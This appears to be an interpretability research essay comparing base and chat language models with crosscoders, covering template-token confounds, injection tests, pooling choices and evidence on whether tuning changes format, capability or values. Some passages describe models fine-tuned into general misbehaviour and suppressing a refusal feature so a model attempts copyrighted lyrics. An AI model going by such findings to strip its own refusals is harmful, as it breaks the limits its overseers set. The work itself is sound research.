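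I would put more weight on a missing comparison.

The baseline is unmodified web text, so the test doesn't separate the effect of inserting the tokens most associated with a latent from the effect of inserting any out-of-place tokens. In the one configuration where Ma and colleagues compared the eight methods, putting tokens at the front worked best for 69.7% of latents. Inserting random tokens in the same places would show how much of the effect depends on which tokens are inserted.

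In the same configuration, injection raised the mean firing strength from 416.5 to 549.8, which is 94% of the way to the 558.3 measured on real reasoning. The median rose from 26.2 to 68.5, only 36% of the way to the 144.2 measured on real reasoning. A few strongly firing latents probably dominate the mean, so injection may reproduce the usual firing of some latents much better than that of others.

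Results also varied between models. At layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B, the layer Minder and colleagues used for their crosscoders, 56% of candidates failed on one dataset and 43% on the other. Nearly all of those effects were small or medium, with large effects in only 2% and 1% of candidates, respectively.

### Token concentration

Ma and colleagues also measured how much of each latent's total firing came from its 30 favourite tokens. In the 14 configurations, between 30% and 78% of latents got more than half of their firing from those tokens. This is much cheaper to compute than an injection test, but it doesn't predict the outcome well:

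| Source of reasoning text | Latents with concentration above 0.5 | Latents that failed injection |
|---|---|---|
| s1K (hard maths problems) | 42% | 78% |
| General Inquiry (varied questions) | 71% | 70% |

Each figure is an average over seven configurations. The s1K latents were less concentrated but failed more often, and the correlation between the two percentages across all 14 configurations is about −0.17. A latent can fire on many different tokens and still respond strongly when three of them appear in an unrelated text.

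Sparsity gives a mathematical reason to expect latents to settle on such cues. Suppose an activation contains a fixed cue of strength 1, such as the word "wait", plus a reasoning component spread randomly over 100 other directions with a typical strength of 0.1 in each. The two parts are equally strong overall. An L1 penalty that subtracts 0.3 from every component leaves 0.7 of the cue but, by a bound that Ma and colleagues prove, keeps on average at most 0.3% of the reasoning component's squared length. They prove a similar result for dictionaries that keep only the strongest few latents. Turn markers are identical in every conversation, so they would be ideal cues of this kind.

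### Searching for counterexamples

Passing the injection test only shows that a few tokens aren't enough to activate a latent. Ma and colleagues therefore took 248 latents that had passed and used Gemini 3 Pro to generate a hypothesis about what each one detected. The model then wrote non-reasoning text that should activate the latent and paraphrased reasoning that should not. Non-reasoning text counted as a false alarm if it activated the latent to at least half of its maximum strength on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted as a miss if activation stayed below 5% of that maximum. The search stopped after three of each or after ten rounds.

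None of the 248 latents passed the controls for token position and style. One activated on phrases that set out the steps towards a goal, including directions for tourists walking to a ruined temple. Another activated on first-person planning ("First, I need to") but not on the same reasoning in the third person.

The standard is very strict. With five candidates of each type per round, a latent that handled 94% of paraphrases correctly would be expected to miss three in 50. Most latents did worse than that, since 75% of the searches whose length Ma and colleagues report ended within two rounds. The test lacks a positive control, a latent already known to be genuine that should pass. Ma and colleagues also note that reasoning could be spread over many latents, in which case no single latent would pass.

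### Injection for chat-only latents

The test needs some changes for chat-only latents. If a latent supposedly detects refusals, the comparison text should be conversations without a refusal. These already contain all the template tokens, so none need to be inserted. If the latent fires just as strongly at the same tokens after a normal answer, it is responding to the tokens rather than to the refusal.

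Inserting turn markers into web text shows whether the markers have an effect without a conversation around them. The researcher should insert the reserved token, because Zhan and colleagues found that chat models treat the same characters differently when they are encoded as ordinary tokens.

Content words need more care, because adding one can change what the user is asking for. Latent 4622 fires when the user wants a detailed or lengthy recipe. One could test whether it responds to the word "lengthy" by using a message about walking down a lengthy corridor. If the latent fired there, it would be responding to the word. Adding "lengthy" to a recipe request couldn't distinguish a response to the word from a response to the request, because the user would then be asking for a lengthy recipe.

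A crosscoder computes each latent's firing strength from both models' activations. Testing altered text therefore requires running it through both models, and the firing strength alone won't show which model's activations caused a change. Measuring the component of each model's activation along the latent's chat direction would help show which did.

### Which token to read

A conversation produces one activation per token, but many methods need a single vector or number per conversation. This reduction is called pooling, and the choice of pooling method can determine the result. Suppose a 20-token prompt ends its request with the word "bomb", and an SAE latent for danger fires at strength 4 on that word in both the base and chat models. In the chat model, the latent also fires at strength 6 on the last template token.

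| What the researcher reads | Base | Chat | Apparent finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last template token | 0 | 6 | new in the chat model |
| Last word of the request | 4 | 4 | no change |
| Maximum over all tokens | 4 | 6 | 1.5 times as strong |
| Mean over all 20 tokens | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 times as strong |
| Mean without the 8 template tokens | 0.33 | 0.33 | no change |

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) finds that chat models encode harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the template tokens that follow it. Researchers who read only one of these positions would capture either recognition of harm or the decision to refuse, and could easily mistake one for the other.

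Averaging activations over an answer's tokens can miss information that is clearer at the template tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the template tokens that open an assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. In chat models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and gpt-oss families, activations at the inserted tokens separated harmful from harmless text far better than activations at the answer's own tokens.

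*Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* trains its crosscoders on one position, the "final prompt token", but does not state whether the prompts were in a chat template. If they were, and the template included the tokens that open the assistant's reply, the final token belongs to the template. If the prompts were plain text, the final token is the end of the user's request. The crosscoder results may therefore describe a single template token.

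The same phrase can't be literally correct for the study's linear probes, which compare a preferred and a rejected answer to the same prompt. At the last token of the prompt, the model has processed neither answer, so the two activations are identical and no probe could do better than 50% accuracy. The probes reached between 77% and 89% on the models before further training, so they must have used activations from a token after the answer began, probably the last token of the whole text. With a template, that could be a marker or line break that closes the turn. A probe there might also pick up the answer's length, or whether the 1,024-token limit had cut it off.

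All the models in this study had already been chat-tuned, so unfamiliar chat-template tokens are unlikely to explain its results. But its SAE analysis masks template positions, while its crosscoders may use only those positions, so the two analyses could cover different parts of the text.

### Over-control

Over-control removes part of the effect under study along with the confound. The risk is serious here because chat models seem to prepare refusals at template tokens, as Leong and colleagues' patching experiments suggest. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that every model tested refused fewer harmful requests without the template tokens that normally follow the request. Someone who masked those tokens could conclude that tuning had barely changed how the model handles such requests.

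The remedy is to keep the position and vary the content. Let $a_m(r)$ be the component of model $m$'s activation along a latent's direction, at one fixed template token, after request $r$. The quantity of interest is

$$D = \left[a_{\text{chat}}(\text{harmful}) - a_{\text{chat}}(\text{harmless})\right] - \left[a_{\text{base}}(\text{harmful}) - a_{\text{base}}(\text{harmless})\right]$$

If the chat model's values are 6.0 and 1.5, and the base model's are 2.5 and 2.2, then *D* = 4.5 − 0.3 = 4.2. Anything the marker adds equally to both requests cancels within each model. Comparing the models on the harmful request alone would give 3.5, which mixes the effects of the request and the marker. Minder and colleagues wrote minimal pairs for their latents that provide the same kind of contrast on the crosscoder's shared firing strength.

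A large *D* could still arise because the base model can't gather information at a marker it never learned to use. Repeating the measurement at the last word of the request, and again with plain speaker labels, would help rule out this explanation.

Template tokens do not always carry content. *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers* tests this in an image generator whose template tokens attract a lot of attention. Swapping in the template states from a different prompt changed those states by 36% in relative terms, but the object in the picture stayed essentially the same. The paper concludes that the tokens carry the prompt's meaning only weakly.

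Replacing the template states with an average over many prompts sometimes did more damage, changing the number of objects or the object itself. No single prompt would produce such an average, so it can disrupt a model even when little information is lost. For language models, too, swapping in template activations from another real conversation seems safer than using an average.

### A regression check

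Separate results for each region can still mislead if the regions differ in other ways. Li and Merrill (2026) had this problem in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, which compares Olmo 3 7B, a standard transformer, with Olmo Hybrid 7B, which adds recurrent layers. They scored both models on the same next tokens after the same text. The hybrid's average advantage was 0.0384 nats (units of log-probability) on content words such as nouns and verbs, and 0.0238 on function words such as "the" and "of".

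Content words are also rarer than function words, which might explain why the hybrid's advantage is larger on them. Li and Merrill therefore fitted a regression that controlled for word frequency, difficulty, position in the text, position within a word, and whether the token had appeared before. The hybrid's advantage was still larger on content words. They report the raw averages to describe the text as it is, and the adjusted effects to test one explanation for those averages.

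A version for base and chat models could predict the KL divergence at each token $i$ of a shared text:

$$\text{KL}_i = \alpha + \beta_{\text{region}(i)} + \gamma_1\,\text{position}_i + \gamma_2 \log \text{frequency}_i + \gamma_3\,\text{markdown}_i + \gamma_4\,\text{difficulty}_i + e_i$$

Here $\beta$ is the effect of the region, $\text{markdown}_i$ is 1 for a formatting symbol and 0 otherwise, and $e_i$ is the residual. If the early-response effect shrinks towards zero when the markdown term is included, formatting probably accounts for much of it.

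The regression can't separate the effect of being in the template from the effect of being a turn marker, because turn markers normally occur only in the template. It can separate the two effects for "user", "model" and line breaks, which also occur in ordinary text. Controlling for difficulty could also remove part of the effect of chat tuning, because Li and Merrill measure difficulty by the average loss of the two models, and tuning changes the chat model's loss. Using only the base model's loss avoids this problem.

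### An audit of ten invented latents

The following latents and all their numbers are invented. Each has a label that someone might have given it after reading its strongest examples. The template share shows where it fires. The other columns show what percentage of its usual strength remains in four tests:

- **Plain labels:** "User:" and "Assistant:" replace the template.
- **Injection:** the latent's favourite tokens appear in text without the supposed property.
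- **New content:** the position and style stay the same, but the content no longer has the property.
- **New style:** the content stays the same, but the usual layout, length or tone is gone.

| Latent and label | Template share | Plain labels | Injection | New content | New style | Sorted as |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, new turn | 99% | 3% | 94% | 97% | 98% | format |
| B, assistant to speak | 96% | 81% | 88% | 92% | 95% | format |
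| C, dangerous request | 93% | 76% | 5% | 4% | 94% | content |
| D, medical advice | 6% | 97% | 91% | 89% | 7% | style |
| E, careful explanation | 4% | 95% | 12% | 84% | 11% | style |
| F, user's factual error | 46% | 83% | 8% | 9% | 90% | content |
| G, legal question | 3% | 98% | 92% | 10% | 96% | undecided |
| H, friendly greeting | 12% | 94% | 20% | 90% | 15% | style |
| I, refusal | 95% | 12% | 6% | 8% | 93% | undecided |
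| J, mathematical skill | 5% | 96% | 9% | 48% | 52% | undecided |

In the audit, a latent keeps its strength if it retains 70% or more of it, and loses its strength if it retains 30% or less. A latent counts as format if it fires mainly on template tokens and keeps its strength with new content. It counts as style if it loses its strength with a new style. To count as content, it must lose its strength with new content, keep it with a new style and with plain labels, and barely respond to injection.

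Template share alone would group A, B, C and I together. Replacing the template's markers with plain labels stops A from firing, because A needs the real marker, but B still fires because it responds to any change of speaker. Changing the content distinguishes C from A and B, because C fires at the same token only after a dangerous request, and masking the template would have removed C entirely.

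Latent D looked like it represented medical advice because its strongest examples were medical answers with many headings. But it activates most strongly on heading symbols, and it also activates when they appear in a recipe. Latent E tracks length and doesn't activate when the same explanation is given in two sentences. Latent H tracks a cheerful tone.

Without the injection test, feature G would have looked like a content feature. It fires on the word "liability" wherever it occurs, so the next step is to ask legal questions that avoid the word. Feature I depends on the request, but disappears when plain labels replace the chat template. The chat model may have stopped refusing without its template, or it may still refuse and represent the decision elsewhere. Reading its answers would show which. Feature J loses about half its strength when either the content or the style changes. It may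 respond to a combination of mathematics and the look of a finished solution. Testing this would require correct and incorrect solutions of the same length and layout.

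## How much of the difference is capability or values

It would be convenient to know that, say, 70% of what chat tuning changes is formatting and the other 30% is capability or values. The published percentages can't be combined into such a figure, because each is a share of something different:

| Figure | What it counts | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18% | chat-only latents | all 73,728 latents in the BatchTopK crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B |
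| 40% | latents that fire mainly on template tokens | the 134 chat-only latents |
| 50% | divergence removed by patching the 1,588 most chat-specific latents | the KL divergence at response tokens 2 to 10 with no latents patched |
| about 50% | divergence removed by patching only the template tokens | the KL divergence between the two models over full responses |
| 59% | rise in disclaimers that appears even without the template | the 41-point rise between the models' usual formats |

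The first four rows use results from Minder and colleagues, and the last uses Maczan's experiment on how models describe themselves.

A share of latents counts each latent equally, no matter how rarely it fires or how little it affects the output. A share of KL divergence gives most weight to the tokens where the two models' predictions differ most. A share of behaviour depends on which behaviour the researcher measures and which prompts they use.

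Suppose tuning adds ten latents, nine for formatting and one for refusing dangerous requests. In a test set of 1,000 conversations, formatting adds a total divergence of 20 to each conversation, and refusal adds another 100 to each of the 10 conversations that contain a dangerous request. Refusal is then 10% of the new latents and about 5% of the divergence (1,000 out of 21,000), but it accounts for all the change in how often the model helps with dangerous requests. With the same models, refusal's share of the divergence would be 71% if half the conversations contained such a request.

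The 0.18% also excludes concepts that both models have but use differently, so it doesn't show that tuning left the other 99.8% of the model unchanged. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, only 61% of the shared latents point in nearly the same direction in both models (cosine similarity above 0.9), and about 24,000 don't. Some of these differences are probably noise from training the crosscoder, but some could be real changes.

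### The case that tuning mostly changes presentation

According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, a language model gets nearly all its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly teaches it which format to use with people. Zhou and colleagues proposed this in *LIMA* (2023), where fine-tuning on 1,000 examples made a base model a strong instruction follower. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) got base models to follow instructions with a carefully designed prompt and no fine-tuning.

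Critics have replied that on many tasks performance keeps improving with much more tuning than this. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, argue that the two sides are partly talking past each other, because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely. They propose measuring how much information one must add to a model before it can do a task:

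$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\left\{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta\right\}$$

Here $T$ is the task, $\delta$ is the target score, $\theta$ is the model's weights, and $P$ is a program that can use the model. The complexity $C$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that reaches the target. The program might contain a few training examples, a small change to the weights or a prompt, so all three kinds of evidence for the hypothesis can be measured in bits. Nobody can compute the true minimum, but the length of any program that reaches the target is an upper limit.

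Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimated how long a program must be to get a given level of performance out of a model. They tested three open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on mathematical reasoning, translation and instruction following. For some of these tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. Getting the best performance out of a model that had only been pre-trained typically took a program of megabytes to gigabytes, but after post-training, a program several orders of magnitude shorter achieved the same performance.

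This supports a modest version of the hypothesis, in which pre-training makes the performance possible and post-training makes it much easier to elicit. The stronger version, in which tuning only selects a format, is hard to reconcile with programs that are gigabytes long.

Program length also doesn't distinguish changes in presentation from changes in values. The rule "never help anyone build a weapon" is 32 bytes of plain text, but a model that started following it would have changed significantly. A small change can therefore be superficial in the technical sense and still alter a model's values.

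*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) isolates the part of an aligned model's tuning that only restyles its choice of tokens, and adds that part to the base model. The resulting model matched the aligned model on safety and on avoiding toxic language. It did not match the aligned model on school maths problems or on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and its KL divergence from the aligned model never fell to zero.

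Safety tuning may be shallow, which would explain why safety results depend more on style than capability scores do. But safety tests often check little more than whether the model produces something harmful, so a polite refusal at the start of an answer makes them much easier to pass. This could also explain the difference, and it fits Qi and colleagues' finding that a base model will usually continue a refusal once it has begun.

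Researchers still disagree about what models learn from training on worked solutions to reasoning problems. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of this training, describes a study in which just ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning performance. The model can't have learned correct reasoning from incorrect content, so at least that gain probably came from imitating the format. Good examples may still teach more than format. The survey also covers work arguing that such training mainly adds knowledge of the task and may even make the model's reasoning worse.

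### Evidence that values change

The refusal latents are the best evidence of changed values in the Gemma comparison. In the cheese-making experiment, adding latents 70149 and 20384 produced two distinct kinds of refusal, one about safety and one about stereotypes. The intervention changes the activation at each input token as follows:

$$\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}} \leftarrow \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}} + \alpha\, f_{\max}\, \mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}$$

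Here $f_{\max}$ is the latent's highest firing strength on a large sample of web and chat text, so $\alpha = 1$ means adding the latent at that strength. Latent 70149 changed the answer at $\alpha = 1$, but latent 20384 did so only at $\alpha = 5$, well outside its observed range, so the result for 20384 is weaker evidence about what that latent does in ordinary use.

The model still went on to answer the question both times. The latents may control only the opening of a reply, or the model may have recovered because the question was harmless and nothing else in the conversation called for a refusal. Removing the latent's contribution when someone asks how to build a bomb would be a more informative test, because it would show whether the model depends on the latent to refuse, while adding the latent shows only that it can cause a refusal.

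A change in values doesn't have to involve a new latent either. *Delta-Crosscoder* includes models that had learned to misbehave in general after training on risky financial advice, bad medical advice or reckless advice about extreme sports. It found a direction that controls this behaviour, and adding it to the original models made them misbehave too. The original models evidently already had the direction but did not normally use it. A crosscoder could easily class such a direction as shared, and then even a large change in values would not increase the count of exclusive latents.

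The result was less clear for a model trained to prefer cats. Adding the recovered direction to its original version mostly made that version talk more about animals in general, including dogs and dolphins. Most of the original models in these experiments were already chat models, so base models might respond differently.

### Political alignment in Qwen and Llama

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* gives stronger evidence that model diffing can find differences in values. Its comparison of Qwen and Llama used a dedicated feature crosscoder, which reserves some latents for each model and gives them no direction in the other. The main run reserved 5% of the 131,072 latents, or about 6,550, for each model. The researchers choose this percentage in advance, so the number of exclusive latents does not measure how different the models are.

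Qwen's reserved latents included the feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party, along with narrower ones for the status of Taiwan and Hong Kong. Llama's included one for American exceptionalism. The researchers steered each model with the two main features on 30 prompts and had Claude 4.1 Opus rate the answers. Each feature had a strong effect in its own model and almost none in the other. Steered Qwen brought up the Chinese Communist Party even on prompts about other countries, so the feature isn't just a general tendency towards propaganda. Anthropic reports that the party feature appeared in all five training runs and the American one in four.

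The two models use different chat templates and split text into tokens differently, so the study had to decide which activations to pair. Its algorithm works through the text like this:

1. It skips whitespace and special tokens in both models.
2. It compares the next token from each model. If the text is the same, it pairs their activations.
3. If the text differs, it adds tokens to the shorter side until the two sides match. For example, one model may have "1989" as a single token where the other has "198" and "9".
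4. It pairs the activations at the last token on each side.

Reserved turn markers therefore never enter the crosscoder's training data, so a latent can't be exclusive to one model just because it fires on them. This is a form of masking and has the same limits, such as letting through role names that are ordinary words. The algorithm aligned 992 of 1,000 sample texts. Seven of the eight failures were conversations, and unusual characters were often the cause.

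Even without this precaution, formatting would be a poor explanation for the party feature. Suppressing the feature changes whether Qwen is willing to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, and that willingness has little to do with turn markers.

The study can't show that chat tuning produced the difference, because neither model is a base model. Anthropic notes that such features could come from deliberate training or emerge unintentionally from the data, which for Qwen could include the original web text. Calling a feature exclusive to Qwen means that Llama's representations have no matching direction, but Llama may still know the party's positions.

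The study also can't show how common such differences are. Most of the exclusive features matched no meaningful difference in behaviour, and the researchers found the political ones by first picking out features whose descriptions sounded concerning. They recommend using the method to screen for candidates and then testing each one. The method also had trouble isolating exclusive features in preliminary comparisons of base and fine-tuned models, so researchers can't yet use it to count the values that chat tuning adds.

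A second comparison in the same study separates willingness from ability. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B had an exclusive feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material. With the feature suppressed, the model tried to write out the lyrics of "Bohemian Rhapsody" but soon began making them up, so the intervention removed the refusal without improving the model's knowledge of the song.

### What happens when a tuned model learns a new skill

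If new latents tracked new abilities, training a chat model in a specialised field should produce some. Minder and colleagues found none in their medical and reasoning comparisons when they used BatchTopK. The table also gives the number of latents with both Latent Scaling ratios below each of three limits, a count that doesn't depend on the cut-off for direction length.

| Comparison | Exclusive by length | Both ratios below 0.2 | Below 0.4 | Below 0.6 |
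|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat tuning | 134 | 301 | 979 | 2,035 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat tuning | 97 | 382 | 1,263 | 2,073 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat tuning | 17 | 137 | 517 | 1,109 |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical training | 0 | 13 | 55 | 158 |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning training | 0 | 0 | 2 | 22 |

The zero for medical training depends partly on the cutoff, since 13 latents are weak or absent in the earlier model by both ratios. The gap between 13 and 301 is still large, and at least three things could explain it.

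Both models in each pair had already been through general post-training and the template did not change between them, so unfamiliar turn markers could not produce exclusive latents. This must explain some of the gap, but it can't easily explain all of it. About 80 of Gemma's 134 chat-only latents do not fire mainly on template tokens. If medical training had otherwise changed the model as much as chat tuning did, we would expect to find about 80 exclusive latents.

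One explanation is that these models received less training than chat tuning involves, or training that changed them less. This is probably true, although the reasoning model fits slightly less well because its developers deliberately extended the reinforcement learning. Long training can still make small changes, however. The number of exclusive latents found after chat tuning also varies a lot. Llama 3.2 1B has only 17, so a somewhat smaller change could plausibly bring the number to zero.

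BatchTopK favours latents that help to reconstruct both models, so it can miss differences between them. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, a standard BatchTopK crosscoder found a relevant latent for only four or five of the ten deliberately trained models (the paper gives both numbers). Finding no latents with this method is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed. The Delta-Crosscoder method found relevant latents for all ten, and it found no exclusive latents when given two identical copies of Llama, so it would be a good tool for repeating the medical and reasoning comparisons.

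I think the last two explanations account for most of the difference, but the existing data aren't enough to confirm this. One could train two copies of the same base model on the same number of tokens, one on medical text without a template and the other on everyday conversations with a template. A crosscoder for each copy would then show how much the template and the subject contribute.

### Skills without new latents

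A model may also get better at something without acquiring new concepts. Yu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding On-Policy Distillation*, studied a method in which a small model writes its own solutions and a stronger teacher model scores every token. Their main student was the same 1.5-billion-parameter model that Minder and colleagues started from in their reasoning comparison.

Yu and colleagues' crosscoder takes activations from the student before training, the student after training and the teacher. Each latent has one firing strength shared across all three inputs, so they devised a "swap readout" to isolate changes in the student. To read one version of the student, they put its activation into both student inputs and leave the teacher's input unchanged. Any difference in a latent's firing between the two versions must then come from the student.

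Across three teachers, the student neither gained nor lost any features on 3 million tokens of text. More than 98% of its frequently used features changed their firing rate by less than 20%. The crosscoder could find exclusive features when they existed, since it found 42 that belonged mostly to one teacher and 30 that belonged mostly to another, but the student acquired none of these.

With one of the teachers, the features that changed most were those that fire on words such as "Wait", "So" and "maybe". The feature for "Wait" fired 35% less often after training, closely matching the teacher. Changes in these features could affect both the tone of an answer and whether it is correct, because such words also mark the points where a model checks its work, tries another approach or moves on.

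In another experiment, Yu and colleagues measured accuracy on competition maths with and without a warm-up, in which the student first trains on the teacher's solutions:

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 9.7% |
| Student after distillation | 17.6% |
| Student after warm-up and distillation | 22.0% |
| Teacher | 36.3% |

The warm-up changed how much the student used existing features, most notably those for conversation format, reasoning style and mathematical notation, but created no new ones. When Yu and colleagues imposed the same changes on the student that had skipped the warm-up, without altering its weights, its accuracy rose close to 22%. Making the same changes to randomly shuffled features did not help.

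Format and capability are hard to separate here, because changes that include format and style features appear to cause part of a gain in maths accuracy. The student may now finish its answers in a form that the grader accepts, or a more orderly layout may help it reason. Either way, counting new latents would not have detected the improvement at all.

In *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) found instead that training on worked solutions quickly adds many specialised features, while reinforcement learning makes more restrained changes. Yu and colleagues suggest that the source of the solutions matters, because theirs came from the student's own teacher and Shi and colleagues' came from a separate, stronger model. But Shi and colleagues also used an L1 penalty, which is known to make shared features look exclusive. Repeating their comparison with BatchTopK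 would show how many of the specialised features remain.

### What prompts for a skill can show

A more direct way to look for capability is to choose prompts that require a skill and see which latents separate the models on them. Shi and colleagues did this with questions that the base model got wrong and the model trained by reinforcement learning got right. They scored each latent $k$ by its average difference in firing between the two models:

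$$\text{Score}_k = \mathbb{E}_{x \in G}\left[f_k^{\text{RL}}(x) - f_k^{\text{base}}(x)\right]$$

Here $G$ is the set of selected questions for one task. They kept the latents that scored high on every task, reasoning that these must support general ability rather than knowledge of one subject. Disabling these latents made the trained model perform worse, and amplifying them made the base model perform better, even on new tasks.

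The latents affect performance, but it is less clear that they encode a reasoning skill. Keeping only those that score highly on every task removes latents specific to one topic, but it would not remove a latent for giving an answer in the expected form, since every task needs that. Disabling such a latent would lower scores on every task, and amplifying it would raise them.

When one model fails a benchmark question and another passes it, the difference may sometimes lie in how they handle the answer format rather than in capability. On CommonsenseQA, which has five answer options per question, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 20.1%, almost exactly what guessing would produce, and 50.5% after reinforcement learning. Another base model, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 77.6% before further training and only 30.1% after training on worked solutions. It's hard to believe that this training wiped out most of its common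 sense, and trouble with the answer format seems at least as likely.

Selecting questions by outcome can also create differences by chance. If two equally good models each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, independently of each other, the first will fail and the second will succeed on 25% of the questions on average. Researchers can reduce this effect by having each model answer every question several times, then using some of the answers to choose the questions and the rest to measure the difference.

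A valid set of prompts would vary the need for the skill and keep the rest as similar as possible:

- **Format:** the same template, the same layout and the same kind of answer, such as a single number.
- **Length:** questions of about the same length that call for answers of about the same length.
- **Topic and wording:** the same subject and nearly the same words, so that a latent for "price" or "triangle" responds equally to both.
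- **Position:** activations from the same token in each prompt.

For example, two prompts could both begin "A shop sells 12 pens at £3 each." One then asks for the total price and the other for the price of one pen. Both answers are numbers, but only the total requires multiplication. If the base model can give the price of one pen but not the total, the format doesn't explain the failure.

The score can then use the easier question as a control:

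$$\text{Score}_k^{\text{matched}} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{total}}\left[f_k^{\text{tuned}} - f_k^{\text{base}}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{one pen}}\left[f_k^{\text{tuned}} - f_k^{\text{base}}\right]$$

Suppose a latent fires at 8 in the tuned model and 2 in the base model when the prompt asks for the total, and at 7 and 2 when it asks for the price of one pen. The unmatched score is 8 − 2 = 6. The matched score subtracts the difference on the second prompt, which gives 6 − 5 = 1, so most of the original difference is unrelated to multiplication.

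A latent could get a high matched score just by responding to the word "total", so the set needs many pairs with different wording, including some where the harder question doesn't use that word. The last step is to suppress the latent. If the tuned model relies on it to calculate totals, the model should start getting totals wrong but still be able to say what one pen costs.
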